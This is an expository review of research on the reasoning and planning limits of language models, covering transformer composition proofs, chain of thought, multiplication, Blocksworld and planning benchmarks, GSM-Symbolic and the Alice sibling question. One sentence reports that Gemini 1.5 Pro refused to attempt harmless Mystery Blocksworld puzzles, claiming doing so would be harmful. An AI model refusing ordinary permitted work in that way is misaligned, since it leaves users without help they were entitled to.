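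Later in 2024, in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Peng and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proved a limit for many layers without relying on such a conjecture. Their proof treats each layer as one round of limited messages. For a transformer with L layers, it uses a chain of compositions matched to L, which L rounds cannot complete.

### What written steps add

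All these limits apply to models that must answer immediately, except for one result by Peng and colleagues about a single-layer model that writes a chain of thought. They proved that the number of steps it must write for a long series of compositions grows at least as fast as the square root of n/(Hdp), which lengthens the task but does not rule it out.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, compared what transformers can do with and without written steps on the same tasks. One task was to evaluate arithmetic expressions, in a version where all numbers are remainders after division by a fixed prime. Assuming another standard conjecture, they showed that no transformer of fixed depth can give the value directly for all long expressions, unless its size grows faster than any power of the input length. But a transformer with five layers,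 five attention heads per layer and a fixed width can solve all of them by writing out the working. Each line repeats the expression with one operation carried out, as in

(2 + 3) × 4 − 6 → 5 × 4 − 6 → 20 − 6 → 14.

Each line requires little calculation, and a longer expression takes more lines. Feng and colleagues proved similar results for systems of linear equations and showed that models using a chain of thought can solve a broad class of dynamic-programming problems.

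Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed more generally, in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T intermediate steps can compute anything a circuit with T gates can. One can picture each written token as the output of one gate, which the network computes by looking up the earlier tokens that feed into that gate. With enough steps, such a transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a time bounded by a power of the input length.

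Merrill and Sabharwal found in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that a chain only as long as the logarithm of the input length adds little, but one that grows in proportion to the input adds real power on problems that need sequential work.

These are existence proofs, and training may not find the parameters they describe, so Feng's and Li's teams also trained small transformers. Feng's models mostly stayed below 60% accuracy when they had to answer directly, but they learned to produce complete solutions step by step, and then solved longer inputs than those in training. Li and colleagues found that written steps greatly improved accuracy on sequential tasks such as repeated squaring, especially for networks with few layers. Dziri and colleagues had written that the difficulty "cannot be resolved by instructing the model to generate a step-by-step solution".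 That described their fine-tuned GPT-3, but Feng's results, from the same month, show that it does not hold for transformers in general.

### The "hard limit"

By January 2025, a much broader interpretation of the theorems had reached the public. The Quanta Magazine article said in its subtitle that recent results suggested "a hard limit" to the abilities of language models. It described chain-of-thought prompting and similar methods as ways to do "more sophisticated pattern matching", and reported that some compositional problems would always be beyond transformers.

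The proofs show only that for any transformer of a given size, some composition problem is too large for it to solve in one pass. They do not show that there is a single problem every transformer fails. Peng told the magazine that a larger model can solve much harder problems, but that even larger problems are then hard for it again. The same is true of any computer with a fixed amount of time and memory.

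The article did cover the work of Feng and colleagues, and said that it doesn't contradict the limits found by Dziri's and Peng's teams. That is mathematically correct, because the theorems describe different conditions. But the one-pass theorems no longer apply when a user lets a model write out its working. None of the theorems shows that language models only match patterns, because they put bounds on what a network can compute, whatever method it has learned. Haotian Ye, one of Feng's co-authors, gave a fair warning in the article that even if a transformer could in principle solve a hard problem with a chain of thought, real models won't necessarily do so.

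*To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, describes a limit that writing out steps does not remove. It studies state space models, a rival to transformers that keeps a memory of fixed size instead of looking back over the whole text. A memory of fixed size has a limited number of possible states. When a task has more possible answers than that, as multiplication does when the numbers are long enough, the model must fail on many of them, however long its chain of thought. The paper contrasts this with transformers, which can in principle solve any tractable problem if they write out their working.

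### Multiplication without written steps

Multiplication itself turned out to require far less of a model than the 2023 results suggested. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million parameters, to multiply without writing any working. They first trained it on questions with the full working, then removed the working one token at a time from the beginning, training it further after each removal, until it had to go straight from the question to the answer.

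They compared it with GPT-4, which got five worked examples in its prompt but no extra training:

| Model and method | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct answer | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4, written steps | 77% | 44% | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small, trained on answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small, trained to write the steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
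| GPT-2 Small, steps gradually removed | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

GPT-4's accuracy at multiplying four-digit numbers rose from 4% to 77% when it wrote out the steps. The 4% that Quanta Magazine quoted from Dziri's team therefore understates what GPT-4 could do, though it may accurately reflect how the model did when asked plainly. Even with written steps, accuracy fell faster on longer numbers than it would have with a fixed error rate per step. At a fixed rate, 77% with four digits would drop to about 45% with seven, but GPT-4 scored 3%.

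GPT-2 Small's results overturn the claim that transformers cannot learn multi-digit multiplication without writing out the steps. The model has less than a tenth of the parameters of the GPT-2 XL that failed on three-digit pairs in Dziri's experiment, and it was trained on about 808,000 examples for each size, compared with 90 million for GPT-2 XL. But Deng and colleagues used a different training method and format, writing all numbers with the last digit first, the order in which one works out a product by hand. The order matters even when the model answers directly, because it produces an 18-digit product over many forward passes, and each pass can use the digits already written.

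GPT-2 Small could not multiply eleven-digit numbers without writing out any steps, but it reached over 70% accuracy when it wrote only some of them. Ordinary training on questions and answers still failed, as Dziri and colleagues had found.

Working without written steps is harder to learn for less regular tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, GPT-4 scored 91% with written steps and 44% without. GPT-3.5 scored 62% and 3%. Mistral 7B, a mid-sized open model, scored 68% after training to write its steps and 38% after training on answers alone. The gradual method raised its score without steps to 51%, which closed less than half of that gap.

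OpenAI released o1 four months after this paper, so none of these scores comes from a reasoning model. The article in Quanta Magazine named o1 among the largest language models, but the multiplication scores it gave were GPT-4's from early 2023, so they are weak evidence about reasoning models. A test of a reasoning model should switch off its tools, since a model that can run code has the computer do the multiplication, and should report how much working the model wrote. Scores without written steps should go in a separate column, because the one-pass limits still apply to a current transformer that has to answer immediately.

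Deng and colleagues trained and tested each model on numbers of one length, so they did not test Dziri's most striking finding, that models fail to extend a method to larger problems. Progress on that problem has been mostly in addition. Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland and his colleagues included information about each digit's position in a transformer's input. According to Quanta Magazine, they trained the model on numbers of up to 20 digits, and it then added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, compared with about 3% without the position information.

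Malach and colleagues trained Mamba, a state space model, to add numbers of up to five digits while reading from and writing to an external memory, one small piece at a time. It then added numbers of up to 1,000 digits, and they report similar results for multiplication. The experiment shows that a network trained only on short calculations can learn a procedure that works on much longer ones. It does not contradict Dziri's result about GPT-3, because Mamba is not a transformer and its training examples showed every use of the memory.

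## Planning: from Blocksworld failures to parity with classical planners

A planning task consists of an initial state, a set of possible actions and a goal. The solver has to find a plan, which is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state in which the goal holds. This differs from multiplying long numbers, which tests whether a model can carry out a method it already knows.

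The standard teaching example is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks around a table one at a time. Suppose blocks A and B stand on the table and C sits on A, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. Six actions achieve it: unstack C from A, put C down, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B. A solver that puts A on B first has to take it off again, because B cannot move onto C while A is on top of it.

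Planning researchers describe a state as a set of facts, such as "C is on A" or "the hand is empty". Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the action, and effects, which are the facts it adds and deletes. Unstacking C from A requires that C is on A, nothing is on C and the hand is empty. It deletes those three facts and adds that the hand holds C and nothing is on A. A short program can therefore check any plan by applying its actions in turn and testing the goal at the end. It accepts every valid plan, including ones the tester did not think of.

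Classical planners are programs that search for a plan using the same kind of description, usually written in a formal language called PDDL. Three blocks can form 13 different arrangements, five can form 501, and ten can form almost 59 million, so a planner relies on estimates of which states are closer to the goal. Moving every block to the table and then building the goal stacks from the bottom up also solves any Blocksworld problem. This simple method takes at most four actions per block, though that is often more actions than the problem requires.

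### PlanBench and Mystery Blocksworld

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues designed *PlanBench* (2022) as a test of planning that did not depend on common sense, because a model can often answer a common-sense question by recalling what people usually do. Their co-author Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, became a leading defender of the view that language models cannot plan.

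By 2023 the benchmark had about 26,250 prompts. Its main Blocksworld set has 600 problems with three to five blocks. The prompt contains the rules in English, one solved problem and a new problem to solve. GPT-4 solved 206 of the 600 (34%), and InstructGPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 41 (7%). In one printed example, GPT-4's six-step plan was counted as correct although four steps were enough.

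*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 and BLOOM, an open model, solved no five-block problems. The problems are small, but people do not find them trivial. The same paper gives a preliminary human score of 70% on the stricter task of finding an optimal plan.

GPT-4's low score for making plans partly reflects trouble keeping track of the blocks, as well as any weakness in finding the steps. In another PlanBench test, Valmeekam and colleagues gave it a sequence of actions and asked for the resulting state, which required no search. It answered only 32% correctly. In a third test, the new problem differed from the solved example only in the order of the goals, so GPT-4 could have copied the plan from the prompt. It succeeded 77% of the time.

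PlanBench also introduced obfuscated versions of its tasks, which replace meaningful names with random strings or misleading words and leave the logic unchanged. With random strings, "stack B on C" might become "qz3 m8 t1". The best-known version, Mystery Blocksworld, uses misleading words. Obfuscation doesn't affect a classical planner, which never uses the meaning of a name, but a model that relies on what it has read about blocks and stacking loses that help.

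In September 2024, a week after OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, compared them with earlier models on the same 600 problems. These are the scores without a solved example in the prompt:

| System | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 0% |
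| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 0.8% |
| o1-mini | 57% | 19% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |
| Fast Downward, a classical planner | 100% | 100% |

Adding a solved example to the prompt raised GPT-4's Mystery score to 4.3%, the highest of any model before o1. Gemini 1.5 Pro has no score because it refused to answer the Mystery problems, claiming that doing so would be harmful.

Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether low Mystery scores only reflected the difficulty of strange vocabulary, which people would also have, by including in the prompt a translation back into ordinary Blocksworld terms. Language models translate well, so a model that could combine translation with planning should have scored almost as well as on the plain version. GPT-4 reached only 10%. This result supports the view that GPT-4's success on the plain version depended on familiar wording, and it resembles the difficulty with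 combining steps that Dziri and colleagues found.

### How far o1's improvement went

The Mystery problems had been public for some time when OpenAI trained o1, so the team made a fresh version with random strings and a fully formal description. o1-preview solved 37% of it, where earlier models had scored zero, so contamination cannot explain the whole improvement. The drop from 53% is harder to interpret because the prompt's format changed along with the names.

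o1-preview did worse on longer problems. On 110 problems with six to 20 blocks, which need at least 20 steps, it solved 24%, mostly those with fewer than 28 steps. A fixed error rate per step would not explain such a steep fall. Even if all 600 small problems had needed only two steps each, a 98% success rate on them would predict about 64% for plans of 40 steps. Valmeekam and colleagues noticed that the length of o1-preview's hidden reasoning stopped growing on the longer problems, and suspected that OpenAI had limited it. If so, that limit explains part of the low score.

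The team also made 100 problems unsolvable by adding a goal that contradicted the others. o1-preview recognised 27% of them as unsolvable and produced a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54%. When the problems used random names, it recognised only 16% and wrongly declared 11.5% of solvable problems unsolvable. Running o1-preview cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer.

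### Letting the model propose and a program check

Kambhampati proposes combining a language model with an outside checker, which he calls LLM-Modulo. The model proposes a plan, a program tests it, and the model tries again if the plan fails. The system gives out only plans that have passed the test, so the user does not have to trust the model. Valmeekam and colleagues cite earlier results in which this method solved 82% of a subset of the Blocksworld problems and 70% of problems in Logistics, a domain about delivering packages. Where a formal description is easy to write, they recommend having the model translate the problem into PDDL and leaving the search to a classical planner.

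The proposal also helped o1-preview with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them. The model solved 10–12% of problems on its own and about 43% in an LLM-Modulo system, according to results from Kambhampati's group cited in *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026).

Kambhampati's group based the proposal on a theory that ordinary language models work by "approximate retrieval", producing text that resembles what they have seen, and that retrieval alone cannot solve planning in general. In autumn 2024 they put o1 in a separate class of "large reasoning models" and described it as an approximate reasoner. They guessed that reinforcement learning had taught it which steps in a chain of thought tend to be useful, but still objected that it did not guarantee a correct plan.

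There is reason to check plans even if this theory is wrong. A model that is right 98% of the time will still give a wrong plan for one problem in 50, and running a checker takes very little compute. But a checker needs a formal description of the task, and it can only reject bad plans. If the model never proposes a valid plan, the loop of proposing and checking ends without one, and this does not prove that the problem is unsolvable.

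### Language models against the competition winners

The strongest evidence against the view that language models cannot plan comes from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, by the planning researchers Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp. They posted the paper in November 2025 and later revised it to include Gemini 3.1 Pro. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in all. The tasks are far larger than PlanBench's. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans across the domains exceed 1,000 steps.

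Each model received the PDDL files for the task, solved examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it could not write and run a search program. VAL, a standard program for checking plans, tested every answer.

The researchers compared the models with three classical planners: LAMA, which is a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which each won a track of the 2023 competition. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

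GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, only four months after GPT-4.1. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning probably explains most of the difference. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, solved 157, Gemini 3 Pro 233 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 245. Among the planners, LAMA solved 204, DecStar 227 and Scorpion Maidu 234.

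The next table shows the results by domain for the best planner overall and two of the models. Each number is out of 45, except in the last row. Obfuscation does not affect the planners.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches to children with allergies) | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
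| Floortile (robots painting a pattern) | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (collecting samples and images on a planet) | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages by vehicle) | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| Total of 360 | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

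Gemini's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu comes entirely from two of the eight domains, Childsnack and Spanner, where the same few actions repeat many times. Gemini solved 36 more tasks than the planner in those two domains and 25 fewer in the other six combined, so a different choice of domains could easily have put the planner ahead. Taking the best of the three planners in each domain would give 253 solved tasks and taking the best of the models would give 247, so "rival", the word in the paper's title, is a fair description.

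The planners kept a clear lead in three domains. LAMA solved 34 tasks in Rovers, more than twice as many as any model. Scorpion Maidu solved 22 in Sokoban, where one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. All three planners solved every task in Miconic. The planners also led narrowly in Transport with ordinary names.

High scores in Blocksworld don't necessarily show skill at searching. In the reasoning that Google makes visible, Gemini often moved every block to the table and rebuilt from there. Using this method on a large problem mainly requires keeping accurate track of the blocks over a long series of moves, which GPT-4 could not do even with five blocks. GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps in Miconic.

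### What obfuscation did to the scores

When random strings replaced all names, GPT-4.1 fell from 20 solved tasks to none, DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93, GPT-5 from 205 to 152, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 245 to 231. Most of these models still benefited from meaningful names, but the near-total failures of 2023 and 2024 had disappeared.

Small differences within a domain mean little, because each model had one attempt per task. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved 39 Blocksworld tasks with random names and 35 with normal names, although the normal names should have helped.

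Gemini 3.1 Pro could often recognise the domain behind the random strings. In its visible reasoning, it identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, so it may have drawn on methods it had met in training. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. With the random strings, it solved seven fewer tasks in the four domains it did not identify (134, down from 141) and a net seven fewer in the four it did (97, down from 104). This suggests that recognition was not the main reason for its success, because the drop should then have been larger in the unidentified domains. The visible reasoning may be incomplete, so this comparison cannot rule out recognition altogether.

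New tasks also protect only partly against contamination. They prevent a model from repeating a memorised plan, but not from applying a general method it has read about. For most purposes, applying such a method to a new task counts as planning, and classical planners also use methods that people designed.

### Which claims the new results overturn

Results from GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro overturn the claim that language models cannot plan, if "language model" includes reasoning models and "plan" means finding any valid plan for a formally described task. Both models planned without tools, on new tasks, and under a stricter test than the one the claim was based on.

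Kambhampati's group could reply that they had already put reasoning models in a separate class. The claim would then cover only models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and the 20 tasks that GPT-4.1 solved are consistent with it. But a reader in 2026 learns little from this narrower claim about the systems that developers now recommend for hard problems. *Search, Fail, Recover* (July 2026), a paper on training models to correct their mistakes, still describes Blocksworld as a task on which "standard autoregressive models" fail beyond a few blocks, citing work from 2023 and 2024. The word "standard" may make that description true, but a reader could easily think the description covers every current model.

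The theory of approximate retrieval is harder to assess, because a defender can always classify a successful model as something other than a retriever. But the theory does imply that a model that depends on familiar wording should fail when the wording changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed that test in all eight domains.

The objections about computing resources and guarantees still stand. The planners ran on a single processor core and often finished in seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the models used orders of magnitude more energy and time than the planners. The 30-minute limit therefore did not make the comparison equal, and more time or memory might have helped the planners. The models were limited too, since Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used all 65,536 of its reasoning tokens on an obfuscated task.

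Counting any valid plan as a success also favors the models. Finding a shortest plan and knowing that it is the shortest is much harder, and Corrêa and colleagues write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage there. Even when any valid plan counted, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce one for 115 of the 360 tasks, so a user would still want a program to check its plans.

### Tests that models failed in 2026

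Reasoning models score low on several newer tests, though the tests measure different things. In January 2026, Monti and colleagues reduced Sokoban to a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between. The player can only push the box towards the goal, so the model only has to repeat one move the right number of times. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B all became much less accurate once the solution needed more than about 25 moves. Monti and colleagues suggested that this reflects a fundamental limit on planning ahead, and compared the shape of the decline with the results of Apple's puzzle paper, whose puzzles included a version of Blocksworld.

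Their own analysis points instead to counting. The map is drawn in text characters, and a model that misjudges its length gives the wrong number of moves. The scoring allowed no error, so a plan with 49 moves instead of 50 counted as a complete failure.

A further experiment supports this explanation. The team had GPT-5-mini describe the corridor in PDDL and pass the description to a classical planner, which did all the planning. Accuracy improved only modestly. Errors in the PDDL syntax occurred only seven times in 320 runs. In most of the other failures, the description did not match the map, so the planner solved a different corridor from the one in the drawing.

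Corrêa's Sokoban tasks avoid this difficulty because PDDL names every square and lists which squares adjoin. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 15 of the 45 tasks, and in other domains they wrote valid plans far longer than 25 steps, so those two models have no general limit of about 25 moves. The smaller models that Monti and colleagues tested, at medium reasoning effort and with at most 32,768 tokens per answer, might have such a limit, but a limit on counting fits the evidence better.

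*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, February 2026) introduced a more demanding test, in which a model has to get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. It has 30 steps, and at each step it sees the title of the current page, the pages it has visited and up to 50 links. It cannot see the articles or the wider network of links, so it has to guess where each link leads.

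On the easy level, where three or four links are enough, most leading models succeed in more than 90% of games. The hard level consists of 100 games with a shortest route of seven or eight links. These are the success rates there, including results from a later revision of the paper:

| Model | Hard games completed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 29% |
| Gemini 3 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17% |
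| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% |

With only 100 games, chance could explain the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but not the low scores for all the models. It is less clear how much the low scores reflect poor planning, because a player also needs to know which obscure pages link to each other. Ziomek and colleagues have no human scores for the hard level, but they did compare Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 with people on a set of much easier daily games. People reached the target 98.5% of the time, while the models always reached it and wasted fewer steps.

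Most failures on the hard level involved repeatedly returning to the same pages. Gemini 3 revisited a page in 86% of the hard games and won a tenth of those, but it won every hard game in which it didn't revisit a page. Its reasoning often mentioned being stuck, and then it chose the same link again. Ziomek and colleagues conclude that the models are good at planning but bad at replanning.

The harness may contribute to this looping. At every step, it gives the model a new prompt that lists the visited pages but omits the reasoning behind earlier choices. In one game, Gemini 3 reached the page on the Parthenon at step 9 and again at step 15, and both times its reasoning favored going to Athens, for much the same reasons. At step 26 it identified the loop, tried Ephesus and later won. Letting the model keep notes on what it had tried would show how much of the looping comes from not having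 this record.

Models also struggled to change plans in a more practical test. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, June 2026), by a team unrelated to the original PlanBench's, gave models 327 retail tasks and a library of 1,665 software tools. The models had to search for suitable tools and use the output of one as the input of the next. GPT-5.4 completed 52% of the tasks under normal conditions. In a harder version, the testers replaced some of the tools it needed with ones that failed or returned useless answers, but left at least one route to the solution open. When only the longest route remained, GPT-5.4 completed 11%. Models did especially badly when a broken tool returned a wrong value without an error message, since they had no sign that their plan had failed.

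## Reworded problems and unlikely answers

Other researchers have made much smaller changes than replacing every name in a planning task with a random string. They found that models became less accurate after changes such as a new number in a school arithmetic problem. Some concluded that language models match each question to similar ones in their training data instead of reasoning. The results do not establish this, because a solver who makes more mistakes on unfamiliar questions may still be reasoning.

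### New numbers in school arithmetic

GSM8K, published in 2021, is a set of more than 8,000 primary-school arithmetic word problems. By 2024 GPT-4o answered 95% of the test questions correctly, but the questions had been online for three years and may have been in the model's training data. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested how much such scores depend on the exact questions. The team, mostly at Apple, turned 100 of the test questions into templates whose names and numbers could be changed, then generated 50 versions of each to make 50 tests of 100 questions. Every prompt included eight solved problems and asked for step-by-step work.

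They also made some questions longer by adding clauses. In one template, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so the answer is $31. An added clause lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which reduces the answer to $24. A second added clause takes 25% off any bill above $10, which reduces it further to $18.

In the last set of problems, they added a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

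These are the percentages of correct answers for seven of the 25 models:

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two added clauses | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
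| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues write that all models did worse with new names and numbers, but in their results o1-mini and Llama 3 8B did slightly better. New numbers lowered scores more than new names did. The researchers suggest contamination as one explanation and hypothesise more broadly that current language models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning".

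The added clauses sharply lowered small models' scores. Some decline is to be expected from any solver, since longer problems offer more chances to go wrong. But o1-preview, the strongest model in the study, scored 92.7% on the standard versions, 95.4% with one added clause and 94.0% with two.

### How much of the drop could be chance

Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov objected in 2025 that several of the differences are not statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues had compared each model's 50 new scores with its score on the 100 original questions, and their test treated the original score as exact even though 100 questions are a small sample. If o1-preview's true success rate was 92.7% on both the original and new questions, it would score 96 or more on a set of 100 about 14% of the time.

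The spread among the 50 new scores is no larger than chance would produce either. If a model gets each question right with probability p, independently of the others, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 10√(p(1 − p)) percentage points. For Gemma 2 9B, with p = 0.791, that is about 4.1 points, and the paper reports 3.0. The actual figure can be lower because a model gets some questions right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, so its score varies less.

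Twenty-one of the 25 models had an original score above the centre of their new scores, which is harder to dismiss. But this is much weaker evidence than 21 heads in 25 coin tosses, because every model answered the same 100 questions. If the original numbers happened to be easy, all the models would have benefited. The new versions do have somewhat more three-digit answers. When Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations that Gemma 2 9B wrote out, 98.9% were correct on the original questions and 98.3% on the new versions. Over a solution with four calculations, that difference would account for about two of the eight points Gemma lost.

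In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a question should answer it correctly every time, not 79% of the time, whatever the people in it are called. Similarly, a pupil who has mastered primary-school maths but not secondary-school maths will always pass primary-school questions and fail secondary-school ones. But Gemma 2 9B sometimes failed a version of a question with different names even when it had answered the original correctly.

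This reply shows that the model was unreliable, which is a different claim from the one about falling scores. Any solver who occasionally makes mistakes would also be unreliable by this standard. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that people's performance varies too. They believe it varies extremely little on questions this simple, but they did not test any people.

### Statements that change nothing

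The irrelevant statements lowered scores by more than chance can explain. Compared with the versions that changed only names and numbers, Phi-3.5-mini lost 60 points, GPT-4o 32 and o1-preview 15.

Some of o1-preview's wrong answers were clear mistakes. One question asks what Liam should pay now for school supplies and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The items cost $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90. Other questions are less clear. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer is $60, the difference in what the buyer paid. Both o1 models gave $39, the difference for the items left after the donation. A person might also assume that the donation matters, since it comes after an "if". Without human scores, we can't tell how many of o1-preview's errors people would also make.

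A model might also use the extra statement because maths problems rarely include useless information. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this by putting eight solved questions in the prompt, each with its own irrelevant statement. Llama 3 8B did no better and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. When the prompt instead contained eight solved versions of the question being asked, without the irrelevant statement, some models still did not improve, but others that were weaker at ordinary questions improved a lot. Mirzadeh and colleagues call this notable but do not explain it.

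Reasoning models released after o1-preview could still be distracted. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) generated arithmetic stories with people who play no part in the solution, then added up to 60 irrelevant sentences. They counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts was correct. In stories with four such people, the added sentences lowered DeepSeek-R1's score from 65% to 25% and o1's from 40% to 25%. Each score comes from only 20 problems, so o1's drop was three problems and R1's was eight. The sentences also made the text much longer, which may have caused part of the drop.

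### Alice's brothers and sisters

*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) reports much larger swings on a much simpler question: if Alice has N brothers and M sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also her brother's sister. Models that get it wrong usually answer M.

The team used four versions of the problem with different small numbers and three prompts, one of which forbade written working. They ran each combination at least 30 times. GPT-4o was right 65% of the time on average across all combinations, and Claude 3 Opus 43%. Most other models stayed below 20%, and some were never right.

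The averages hide large differences between versions. GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost always wrong when she had one brother and four sisters. With 60 runs per version, chance can shift a score by ten or fifteen points, but not from nearly 100% to nearly zero. Taking the most common of many answers does not correct the errors, because even GPT-4o's most common answer was wrong on the version with four sisters. Nezhurina and colleagues argue that GSM-Symbolic offers no comparable evidence against strong models. By their measure, GPT-4o's accuracy varied by 67 points across versions of the Alice question and by only 7 on GSM-Symbolic.

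Nearly all the models did well on the parts of the problem: how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, and how many girls there are in total. The total number of girls is also M + 1, but the models often missed that Alice is one of her brother's sisters. Adding "Alice is female", which the word "she" already implies, raised the average scores.

The number of sisters seems to have affected the models' results, although Nezhurina and colleagues call the four versions equally difficult and all four have the same structure. GPT-4 did best with one sister. When the prompt stated that Alice is female, GPT-4o did well with one or two sisters and worse with four or six. A short list of girls may be easier to write out and count.

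Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, shortly after the first version of the paper, and answered every version of the question correctly except the one with six sisters. The team suspected that Anthropic had trained it on their question, so they tried a related one: Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has three sisters and Bob has six brothers, so how many brothers does Alice have? Claude did far worse on this. To see whether training could produce such a pattern, the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original question. Its accuracy rose from nearly zero to nearly perfect on most versions of that question, but it still did poorly on the one about Bob. Marcus had suspected this kind of patching with GPT-3. The experiment shows that patching can produce this pattern, but not that Anthropic did it.

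Reasoning models did better. o1-preview answered nearly every time correctly on the original question, the one about Bob, and a harder one about counting cousins on both sides of the family. This overturns any claim that language models cannot solve the Alice question, if the claim includes reasoning models that can write out their working. o1-mini mostly failed the cousins question. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy ranged from nearly 100% down to 20% on a version about male and female friends.

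The team then wrote a question that o1-preview could not answer reliably. Alice has three male and M female colleagues, and Bob has one male and two female colleagues. Within each circle, everyone is a colleague of everyone else. Matilda belongs to both circles, and the question is how many female colleagues she has. She has M in Alice's circle (Alice and M − 1 others) and one more in Bob's, so the answer is again M + 1. From M = 1 to M = 6, o1-preview's score fell from over 80% to under 60%, and o3-mini's fell from over 90% to under 10%.

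Some versions of this question may be harder to read than others. When M is 1, Alice's only female colleague has to be Matilda, but when M is 6, the reader has to notice that "in total" means Matilda is already among the six. A careful reader should notice this, so the failures still count, but they may reflect a misreading of one phrase more than a general weakness in reasoning.

### Why an improbable answer should be harder

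In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted failures from the way models are trained, whereas the studies of Alice and of school arithmetic found failures first and then looked for explanations. Pretraining rewards a model for assigning high probability to text that is common on the internet. McCoy and colleagues expected this to affect even tasks in which probability should be irrelevant, such as decoding a cipher.

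Their argument uses Bayes' rule. The best continuation of a prompt is the output with the highest P(output | input), and for a given input this is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output).

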